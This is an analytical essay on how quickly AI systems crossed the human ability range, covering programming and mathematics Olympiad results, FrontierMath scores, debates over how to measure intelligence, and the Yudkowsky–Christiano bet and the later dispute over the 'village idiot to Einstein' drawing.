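In 2024, OpenAI entered a version of o1 with additional training on programming in the International Olympiad in Informatics, the leading programming contest for school students. The model competed under the same rules as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions for each.

The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. Software designed by OpenAI's researchers then ran the candidates on test inputs, grouped those that behaved identically and chose 50 to submit. The model scored 213 points out of 600, better than 49% of the contestants. Submitting 50 candidates at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed, the model would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, so its candidates already included programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection process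 missed some of them.

For o3, OpenAI replaced most of the hand-built selection machinery with more reinforcement learning. The model made about 1,000 attempts at each of the same six problems, and the researchers submitted the 50 that used the most computing. It scored 396, comfortably enough for a gold medal. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3 learned in training to check its work by writing a second program, slow but simple enough to get right, and comparing its answers with those of its faster program.

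OpenAI entered the informatics Olympiad again in August 2025 and scored at gold level, behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The next month, teams of three university students attempted twelve problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level and solved one problem that no university team solved (Breuer 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). OpenAI's system solved all twelve, one more than the best human team.

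### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is harder to automate because contestants must write complete proofs. Each country sends six school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. About half of the contestants receive a medal, and about 8% receive gold.

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Human experts first had to translate the problems into computer-checkable formal languages, and the systems ran for two to three days. A year later DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini, which read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal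 standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it solved five of the six problems. The contest's coordinators graded its work by the criteria they used for students and gave it 35 points, a gold-medal score. OpenAI's system also scored 35.

In July 2026 a model scored the full 42 points at the maths Olympiad for the first time. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that it came from RedNote, a Shanghai company best known for a social media app, and was the lightest model in its family. Two years earlier, DeepMind's specialised systems had needed days of computing and human translators to earn silver.

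These results weaken the idea that reinforcement learning helps only where a computer can mark the answer, since no simple program can judge a proof written in English. DeepMind did not explain how it rewarded its model for good proofs. But it reported using new reinforcement learning techniques that draw on theorem-proving data, along with a curated collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems in the model's instructions.

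### How many months each crossing took

The contests allow a rough estimate of how long AI took to get from the typical contestant to the best in the world:

| Contest | Around the typical contestant | Level with or above the best | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | between May and September 2024 | December 2024 (one mistake in thirty) | 3 to 7 |
| Programming, reasoning models only | September 2024 | September 2025 (ICPC) | 12 |
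| Programming, any AI | February 2022 | September 2025 (ICPC) | 43 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | July 2024 or earlier | July 2026 (full marks) | at least 24 |

Programming has two rows because other AI systems reached the typical contestant's level before reasoning models did. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the average Codeforces competitor in February 2022. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, did better than 85% of competitors before OpenAI released GPT-4o. These systems wrote up to a million candidate programs for each problem and chose among them with a hand-designed method. The crossing took more than three and a half years if it is measured from when any AI first matched typical humans, and about one year if only general language models that reason at length are counted.

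The Olympiad figure is a minimum because a silver medal is already well above the median contestant. Its end point is also generous, since a few students usually get full marks, so a perfect score only ties the best humans. Similarly, the best university teams are not necessarily the best programmers in the world.

These contestants are all highly selected. An ordinary adult would solve almost nothing on the AIME and nothing at the Olympiad, so the crossings in the table start far above the village idiot and cover only the upper part of the human range. A crossing that started from the weakest adults would be longer.

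### Beyond the contests

FrontierMath, which mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, measures models' progress on research mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem in the full set takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. When the hardest tier, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it.

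GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in a single run and 17% in at least one of two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, missing about one problem.

The rise over those fourteen months is partly due to corrections to the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the problems, so the early and late scores come from different versions. If all those errors had made the expected answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. The errors were probably less damaging than that, but they must have lowered the early models' scores somewhat. Models released within months of each other still score very differently on the corrected version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 73.2% for Claude Opus 5,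 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4 and their solutions. This access does not appear to have given its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch AI had withheld, though with so few problems the difference may be chance.

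Epoch AI wrote in January 2026, on its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, that high-school mathematics had still been a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems designed so that only top experts could solve them. It predicted that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. It noted that AI had already solved several previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that it was hard to tell how significant they were or how hard people had tried to solve them.

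By the autumn that doubt no longer applied. Number theorists had tried for over a decade to improve on a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that limit to 240. GPT-6 Astra then helped to lower it to 186, and also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed in more than 80 years.

The million-dollar problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. That is about a century of nonstop work for a single agent.

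People disagree about how much credit the AI deserves for the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with much help from AI, that blowup can happen with no outside force. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, was also proved with AI in November.

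OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came only about 26 months after DeepMind's silver medal. These successes don't show how often AI failed on other open problems, because the companies chose which results to announce.

### The bet on Olympiad gold

Years earlier, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had recorded their odds of an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal, to test their different views of how AI improves. They set out those differences in November 2021, as part of a long online discussion. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence depends on something central that starts to work once enough pieces come together, unlike a dial that someone turns up by 50% each year. Christiano expected steady improvement wherever many people are working on something valuable, and he took the same view of AlphaGo.

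Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding an event on which their views clearly disagreed. Christiano was willing to bet on almost anything in AI, but Yudkowsky said the future is mostly unpredictable, with rare exceptions. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes the bet they settled on. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built in time for one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

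Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano when two systems earned gold-level scores on the International Math Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result. The terms had been slightly unclear, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market page on the bet, quotes Christiano as preferring a system built before the contest. The July results satisfied both versions. Christiano's separate prediction about the hardest problem held up, since both systems failed the sixth problem, the hardest under his rule.

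Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of only 1.1. Christiano later added that a smaller adjustment would be reasonable, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

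He also committed to raising his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, if he lost. He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on how hard people try than on slow, steady growth in scale. But he thought the bet revealed little about the nature of intelligence or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Few people had worked on automatic theorem proving, so a sudden jump there was compatible with his view.

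Both men were also more sceptical than other people. A prediction market on the question stood at 58% soon after Christiano's post, before one trader bet it down to 40%. Another commenter thought most deep learning researchers would have given more than 16%. A forecaster who said 50% would have earned about three times as much credit as Yudkowsky. Christiano also won a small point in the same conversation. Yudkowsky had presented EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play, as evidence against steady progress. It turned out to be roughly in line with earlier improvements, and Yudkowsky conceded the point.

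In 2022 a former Olympiad medallist pointed out in the comments that ordinary algebra software could probably solve most geometry problems, so a machine might win gold in a lucky year without any general ability. Christiano agreed that gold was a noisy measure for machines. But the systems that won gold in 2025 were general language models that wrote proofs in English and didn't depend on this kind of shortcut. This strengthens Yudkowsky's win, because the result is better evidence about general methods than the bet required.

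### A quick crossing?

A defender of the narrow-range claim can point out that reasoning models went from the level of a typical contestant to that of the best in one or two years, while AI usually took decades to do the same in games. The change also began suddenly, as the AIME score of OpenAI's models rose from 12% to 74% between May and September 2024 because of a new training method rather than simply a bigger model.

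Astral Codex Ten's account of the dispute over takeoff speeds gives a numerical version of Yudkowsky's steadily moving arrow. Suppose an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It needs about six years to reach 66, during which hardly anyone takes it seriously, and then goes from 66 to 200 in the seventh year, though its rate of progress hasn't changed. The contest results fit this pattern fairly well, but not the month Yudkowsky gave for the arrow's crossing, and still less the "weeks or hours" he gave for a takeoff.

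The results also support the engineering reading. OpenAI attributed the gain of 1,051 Codeforces points between o1 and o3 to further reinforcement learning, and it also removed hand-built parts. As with AlphaGo Zero, crossing a large part of the human range took more training rather than a new invention.

The practice was expensive, though. In OpenAI's charts, o1's accuracy on the AIME rises steadily on a logarithmic scale of computing, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing as the one before. A company that can increase its spending tenfold in a year will cross the range faster than one that can't. The time a crossing takes therefore depends partly on how much money the developers have, which can't be predicted from the drawing of the village idiot and Einstein.

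This progress also took a lot of human work. In its report on the 2025 gold medal, DeepMind thanked about 50 experts for data and evaluations alone, in addition to dozens of researchers. AlphaCode, AlphaProof and the pretrained models they were built on represent years of earlier research. None of the contest systems improved by redesigning itself, which is how Yudkowsky had expected an AI to improve quickly.

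The training helped much less elsewhere, which is the strongest reason not to generalise from these contests. OpenAI tested its models on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and found that the share of correct answers rose from GPT-4o to o1 by 33 percentage points in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology. A computer can mark all three subjects equally easily, so checkable answers can't be the whole explanation. The gains were probably largest where a question takes a long chain of exact steps. In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer them on some writing tasks.

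## How much does the crossing time depend on how ability is measured?

Language models crossed the upper part of the human range within a year or two at some contests, but had not yet done so in professional work. Giving a single crossing time requires deciding what Yudkowsky's horizontal line measures, and he never gave it a unit. His essay on the website Read the Sequences mentions only distance "in the space of brain designs", which nobody knows how to measure.

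### What the line could measure

If ability is measured by differences in design, the human range is tiny, because all human brains have the same parts. The range could be much wider if ability is measured by engineering effort, because a small design change can take a lot of work to find. METR (2026) suggested expressing effort in money by plotting performance against spending, for people and for AI agents, and finding the budget at which people become better value. METR illustrated this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Ten such improvements would cost about $25,000 and might barely change the program.

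*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 essay, measures the human range in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. Models typically go from failing a benchmark to nearly solving it over about one tenfold increase in effective compute. On human IQ tests, the chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If the two curves are matched, a tenfold increase corresponds to roughly 50 points, so the range from IQ 55 to IQ 145 takes close to two tenfold increases. Its author had expected a narrower range, since human height and weight vary far less than a hundredfold.

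A hundredfold range can look wide or narrow depending on the scale. On a linear scale of computing power that starts at zero, the village idiot is about a hundredth of the way to Einstein, much as Hofstadter wanted. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase has the same length, they are two steps apart. By the essay's estimate, physics would allow roughly 25 more steps above today's hardware before the solar system ran out of resources, so the logarithmic scale looks close to Yudkowsky's drawing.

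Turning computing power into years adds more guesswork. Effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, which gives a crossing time of about two years. But the author thought a tenfold increase might be worth anything from 25 to 100 IQ points, so the crossing time could range from eleven months to more than three and a half years. One reader also objected that benchmark designers choose questions current models can partly answer, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving.

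In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a slower pace. He calculated that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability, with some of the gain going into faster and more numerous copies of the model. At his estimated growth rate of about 1.2 tenfold increases a year, AI would need a little over four years to cover the six standard deviations between IQ 55 and IQ 145. His main evidence was that GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams, and that o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the model before on the AIME and Codeforces. But he got two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase from human brain sizes, and two to four from AlphaGo Zero. At six, a single tenfold increase would cover the whole range.

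Greenblatt also compared two ways of describing the same gap between people. In a profession of 2 million, the median member ranks 1,000,000th, someone four standard deviations higher ranks about 63rd, and one more standard deviation is just past the best in the field. If each tenfold increase adds 1.2 standard deviations, AI would go from 63rd to first in about eight months. Under Greenblatt's alternative rule, each tenfold increase improves a model's rank twentyfold, for example from 100th to 5th, and the same climb would take about 14 months. He suspected that the rank rule fits better at the top of the human range and that standard deviations fit better beyond it.

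The yearly growth in effective compute is uncertain. Epoch AI collected estimates of yearly software progress in pretraining that range from 1.1 to 300 times. Software alone would take 48 years to cross a hundredfold range at the lowest estimate and ten months at the highest. Epoch AI itself judged the rate to be several times a year.

Task scores give another estimate of the crossing time. One project that gives AI models IQ tests recorded a rise from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At that pace, going from 55 to 145 would take between four and a half and six years. The essay on computing power treats this pace as a lower bound, because a model with uneven abilities gets some questions right early and others late, which lengthens the crossing.

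### One crossing, four lengths

Calendar dates avoid these conversions, but someone has to choose where the crossing starts and ends. One possible start is GPT-3, whose short news articles could already pass for a journalist's in May 2020. Yudkowsky has suggested a much later start, saying that AI arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1.

One possible end point for the crossing is matching the best human performance at contests. AI had done this in programming and school mathematics by July 2026, when a model first got full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad. Another end point is beating the best people at nearly all intellectual work, which no AI had done by December 2026.

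| Starting point | Level with the best at contests (July 2026) | Better than the best at nearly all intellectual work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 6 years 2 months | more than 6 years 7 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 years 2 months | more than 2 years 7 months |

The crossing time in the bottom row fits a prediction that AI would cross the human range in "a few years", but the time in the top row is much longer. Using other reasonable dates widens the range of crossing times, with the shortest being the 12 months that reasoning models took in programming contests.

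All of these crossing times are far longer than Yudkowsky's one month and far shorter than the 49 years that chess programs took, and they fit Bostrom's moderate category. Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore too short whichever ends of the human range are used, but the choice determines whether it was off by a factor of 12 or nearly 80.

So far, the choice of starting point matters more than the choice of end point, because the two starting points are four years apart. The times in the right-hand column grow by a month every month, though. According to gentic.news, a March 2026 study by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab forecast that AI would match top human performers by late 2027. If that happened in December 2027, the crossing would have taken 7 years 7 months from GPT-3, or 3 years 7 months from GPT-4o. However, the study relied on benchmark results, which cover only part of intellectual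 work.

Both starting dates also assume that the model could do what the village idiot does. GPT-3 wrote like an adult but could do very few tasks that take a person a long time. Someone who defines the village idiot by the ability to learn an unfamiliar job could say that the crossing has not yet begun.

### Steady on one graph, explosive on another

We can date a crossing without a unit of ability. To say that a model passed the best programmers in September 2025, we only need to know who did better, and stretching the ability axis of a graph doesn't change the date. Units matter for claims about how wide the human range is, whether AI is speeding up, or when a trend will reach some level.

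Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that there is no good unit for ability. The vertical axis of a progress graph needs to be an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 21. Lewis objects that AI researchers measure things related to ability, but nobody knows how the units of those measurements correspond to ability itself. If one pupil gets six questions right on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't make them 50% better.

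An earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, compares benchmarks to funhouse mirrors, which stretch some parts and squash others. If a model's score on 300 mathematics problems rises by 20 percentage points, the model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems. Even the ranking of models can be unclear, because some solve fewer of the easier problems than their rivals but more of the hard ones.

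The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to get around this by combining about 50 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. Epoch AI uses the values that best fit all the scores. If α is 1, raising a score from 27% to 50% takes one unit of ability, and raising it from 50% to 88% takes two.

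Those sizes depend on the choice of curve. Epoch AI also tried a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom, which fitted the data equally well. On that line, the step from 50% to 88% is only about 1.7 times the step from 27% to 50%. An early version of the index made the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found GPT-5 the less impressive advance.

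Log-loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, has exact units, but a model that predicts text twice as accurately need not be twice as capable. Lewis compares log-loss to a person's reaction time, since someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever.

METR's time horizons also have an exact unit, the hour, but a model's time horizon roughly doubles each time it completes another 6% of METR's tasks. A steady rise in tasks completed therefore produces exponential growth in time horizon. If ability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours, to Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12, would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about an eighth as large as the increase from GPT-3, at nine seconds, to Opus 4.5.

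Lewis suspects that the explosive shape comes from how people work. The time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person takes a constant multiple of the time a more able one does. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than the professionals it hired, on tasks drawn from its code, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people.

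These arguments also weaken one piece of evidence for a fast crossing. Both the index and METR's horizons show progress speeding up in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. But benchmark designers began publishing many more tests of reasoning that year, and the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Lewis thinks this could have produced some of the apparent acceleration, but says the evidence is far from conclusive. The contest results from the same period don't have this problem, because they compare models directly with people.

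Lewis thinks money is the least bad unit, because people know what a pound or a dollar is worth to them. But using money doesn't settle how far to extend a trend. One reader calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current pace, the company would take in as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. The same reader said that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis's argument.

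Lewis accepts that people can often rank gaps by size without a unit. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, although nobody can say by how many units. Yudkowsky's claim that the village idiot is closer to Einstein than to a chimpanzee is the same kind of judgement, so it can be meaningful without a unit. But a forecast of the crossing time also needs a rate of progress.

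### Can people and machines share a line?

How the ability scale is stretched matters less if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject the idea that all intelligent beings can be ranked, even roughly, from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a being that does well with some may do badly with others.

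To turn all this into one number, someone has to list the tasks and decide how much each counts. Suppose a model scores 99 at contest mathematics and 20 at learning a new job, and an ordinary person scores 50 at both. If the two abilities count equally, the model averages 59.5 and the person 50. If learning a job counts three times as much, the model's average falls to about 40, below the person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no choice of weights is the correct one, so for any formula that gives a precise level of intelligence, an about equally plausible formula gives a very different level.

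A defender could answer that *g* already gives psychologists a natural set of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one underlying ability explains people's test scores, and they also point out that the pattern in those scores comes from a single species. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests without having the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people. Lewis makes the narrower point that one axis works tolerably well among people and another among language models, but the two don't match well. He suggests that a bat scientist would find human vision astonishing and human sonar atrocious.

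Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that if intelligence lay on a single line, an AI going from below human intelligence to above it would have to pass through the human level. They compare this to a hiker, who must pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit but need not take the same path as anyone else. But they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. If they are right, there is no single answer to when AI reached the level of the village idiot or how long it took to reach Einstein's.

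*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes more moderate approaches, in which an AI can be radically unlike a human but researchers can still compare the two on separate abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning. Each ability then has its own crossing time, as each game and contest did.

The 2025 essay *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* raised a less philosophical objection. When its writer asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words, the model produced 401. The same model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, yet needed hundreds of hours to finish a Pokémon game. The writer could not imagine any upbringing that would produce a person like that, and concluded that humans and AI can't be placed on a single scale.

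OpenAI released o3 the next day, and a reader who gave it the same task reported that it got the word count right. Another reader invited the author to speak exactly 269 words aloud without counting. Language models also read and write in chunks of text that don't always match whole words, which makes counting words harder for them. The author replied that the specific task didn't matter, since models were still "roughly as good as expert humans at X and useless at Y".

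### From worse at almost everything to better at almost everything

Another reader in the same discussion agreed that one line describes current models poorly, but argued that the graph works reasonably well for the longer trend. This reader expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years.

The arithmetic of weights supports part of this reply. If an AI scores lower than a person on every ability, or higher on every ability, the weights don't affect which of them ranks higher overall. They matter only when the AI is ahead on some abilities and behind on others. People who disagree completely about how to define intelligence could therefore agree that AI had crossed the human range, and treat the years in which their answers differ as the crossing time.

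*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a 2025 essay, makes a similar point about the village idiot and Einstein using a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The parody argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because nobody can say whether "larger" refers to height, weight or volume. That argument is obviously wrong for a lorry, which exceeds a person on all three measures. But whether a weather balloon is larger than a person does depend on the definition, because it takes up far more space and weighs much less. The language models of 2026 are more like the balloon, because they beat the best mathematicians at some research problems but usually lose to freelancers at paid projects.

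The essay's author accepts that it may be hard to say exactly when AI reaches human-level general intelligence, just as it is hard to identify the day a baby becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, even though it does happen at some point. The author would set the threshold where nobody can find any more ways in which AI is less capable than people.

That threshold may be too strict. One reader of the essay expected even very skilled AI to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb. The reader also expected it to learn to avoid situations that expose its weaknesses, as people turn on the lights when they enter a dark room. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds and machines are built differently. "Almost everything" allows for such exceptions, but someone has to decide which are small enough to ignore.

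Whether the prediction of less than five years is correct also depends on when the crossing started. If it began with GPT-3, the five years ended in May 2025, and the prediction was wrong. If it began with GPT-4o, the prediction is correct if AI completes the crossing before May 2029.

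## What did Yudkowsky and other defenders say once the crossing took years?

The X user julianboolean_ wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the chart with a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was "completely wrong". In August 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance" and attributed the error at least partly to youthful idealism. He was in his twenties when he wrote the early texts.

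He added three points in his own defence. His peers had rarely managed to offer him a clear bet against his views, but they had here, and he had won. The stretch he had misjudged was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey. AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### Shlegeris takes it back, and Yudkowsky tells him not to

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, pointed other AI safety researchers to the reply. He had once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He called the village idiot claim the most obvious way in which Yudkowsky and his circle had been "super wrong" about how AI would go. As far as he knew, they had never publicly faced up to the error, which had been growing more obvious for eight years. He wanted to hear why Yudkowsky had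 got it wrong, how it changed his view of the rest of the problem, and how much time he now expected between levels of intelligence.

Adam Scholl, another participant, didn't see what evidence Shlegeris had in mind. He read the 2008 essay as saying that the differences between familiar minds tell us little about how large the differences could be in principle. Nothing that language models did could refute that. Shlegeris conceded that he had been sloppy to take Yudkowsky as admitting an error about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next. He agreed with the essay but wished Yudkowsky had been clearer. He also wondered whether Yudkowsky had misread his own essay in the same way, because Yudkowsky's later posts on X fit the interpretation that it was about time.

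Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. He said his mistake was about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he hadn't thought either of them was discussing the space above humans.

Yudkowsky's admission is useful evidence because he never quite commits to a short crossing in the early texts. He had little reason to invent an error while defending his record, and Scholl had just offered him a way out. His memory of what he expected seventeen years earlier could be faulty, but Shlegeris remembered much the same thing. While Shlegeris was at MIRI, he had taken Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. He thought that many predictions from MIRI's circle at the time made sense only on that assumption, and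 he wished they had all been clearer about what they were predicting.

Another participant recalled that Scott Alexander used to explain a "hard takeoff" with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun to build a ring around the sun. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, six and a half years after GPT-3.

Shlegeris's charge of silence was too strong. In April 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that it was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. He had found it easier to imagine a machine with every ability than a machine with only some of them. He thought he could have foreseen that AI would acquire its abilities in some order and so pass through a strange middle stage. This admission explains the error better than youthful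 idealism does. But he didn't connect it to the drawing in that interview, and around the same time a reader of the essay publicly asked whether he had ever acknowledged the mistake. The reader put GPT-2 at about the chimpanzee's level and GPT-4, four years later, above the village idiot's, and concluded that the essay implied an AI at Einstein's level within another year.

### Seven per cent of 75 years

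Seven per cent of 75 years is five and a quarter years, or 63 months. Yudkowsky didn't explain where he got the figure. Sixty-three months before August 2025 was May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, so he was probably measuring from then. Seventy-five years before 2025 was 1950, when Alan Turing published his paper on whether machines can think.

Five and a quarter years is about 274 weeks. Yudkowsky had written of "weeks or hours" for a takeoff and a month for the arrow's crossing.

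| Stretch | Length | Share of AI's history since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| The arrow in the 2006 draft | 1 month | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o to August 2025 | 15 months | 1.7% |
| Yudkowsky's upper limit in 2025 | 63 months | 7% |
| GPT-4o to December 2026 | 31 months | 3.4% |
| GPT-3 to December 2026 | 79 months | 8.7% |

Yudkowsky's 7% figure compares the crossing with the time that came before it, which is a fair test of the drawing's proportions. The drawing does quite well by that test, since the brain-size arithmetic put the human range at about a twelfth of the distance from mouse to human, or 8%. The agreement may be luck, and the crossing wasn't over in August 2025, so 7% was only the share so far.

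The percentage is a weak defence of a forecast about time. If AI had needed 195 years to reach GPT-3 instead of 70, the same five and a quarter years would have been 2.6% of the total, but people would have had just as long to prepare. The share also depends on the starting date. Measured from AlexNet in 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition, it is about 40%.

Yudkowsky's other date doesn't fit this figure. If AI reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o, the crossing had lasted fifteen months when he wrote, and he could have said 1.7%. The later start would also mean that GPT-4 was still below the village idiot when he described it to Patel as lingering near human level. The two remarks are compatible if "near-human" includes somewhat below human, but then the time AI spent there includes the years before 2024. Even fifteen months was far more than the month he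 had once imagined, and AI was still some way from Einstein's level in most kinds of work.

### The bet he won

Yudkowsky didn't name the bet, but it was almost certainly the one he made with Paul Christiano about whether an AI would win Olympiad gold. Yudkowsky had won that bet the month before, when two AI systems reached gold.

The bet is an odd choice of evidence about the crossing, because it was about whether AI would reach a certain standard by a certain date, which could have happened after a long climb or a short one. Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely, though less unlikely than Christiano did. The result does fit a fast crossing in mathematics, since OpenAI's best model struggled with a school examination in May 2024 and a later one won gold fourteen months later. But it doesn't show how fast AI crossed the human range in other abilities.

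He was right that there were few such bets, though Christiano had been willing to make many more. One participant in the 2025 discussion reread part of the two men's 2021 exchange to see who had done better. He judged Christiano slightly ahead because Christiano had expected large investment and revenue before general AI arrived, and fairly smooth improvement in programming. He marked Christiano down for a prediction about the chipmaker Nvidia, though he considered it a side issue, and judged that Yudkowsky had done better on the Olympiad. He found Yudkowsky's side hard to grade because it contained so few confident predictions.

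### Was the drawing ever about time?

Another commenter shared Scholl's reading and was puzzled by Yudkowsky's admission. He had always taken the diagram to be about the vast space above Einstein, and he saw nothing in it about how long AI would take to get there.

Most of the essay supports them. After the drawings, Yudkowsky turns to what a person should aspire to. He compares Einstein's physics to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello, because a human brain is such poor material for doing physics. He advises readers to keep at least one imaginary "galactic supermind" in mind, so that they don't treat Einstein as the top of the scale. The essay is about the limits of human imagination, and almost all of it would still hold if AI took a thousand years to pass from the village idiot to Einstein.

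But the essay on Read the Sequences opens with Yudkowsky saying that he often draws the scale when he lectures on the intelligence explosion, which the original Overcoming Bias version called the "Singularity". People who saw the drawing in those lectures had good reason to connect it with speed, as did anyone who read about the tiny gap and the month-long crossing together in the chapter. Scholl was right about the essay, but the critic on X was right about the forecast Yudkowsky had in mind.

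Scholl also objected that the old debates about takeoff mostly concerned AI far more advanced than anything yet built. If so, the years since 2020 tested only a preliminary stage, and the forecast of an explosion could still be right. But the objection doesn't defend the predicted crossing time, because Yudkowsky's arrow started below the village idiot.

### A curve that is still almost vertical

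Others accepted that the drawing was about time and argued that it was still accurate. One commenter wrote that he would call the curve close to vertical even if getting from village idiot to Einstein took another ten years, two major theoretical breakthroughs and another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest decline sharply. The essay offers him some support, because in it Yudkowsky notes that the universe is 13.7 billion years old and that modern humans have existed for about a hundred thousand years.

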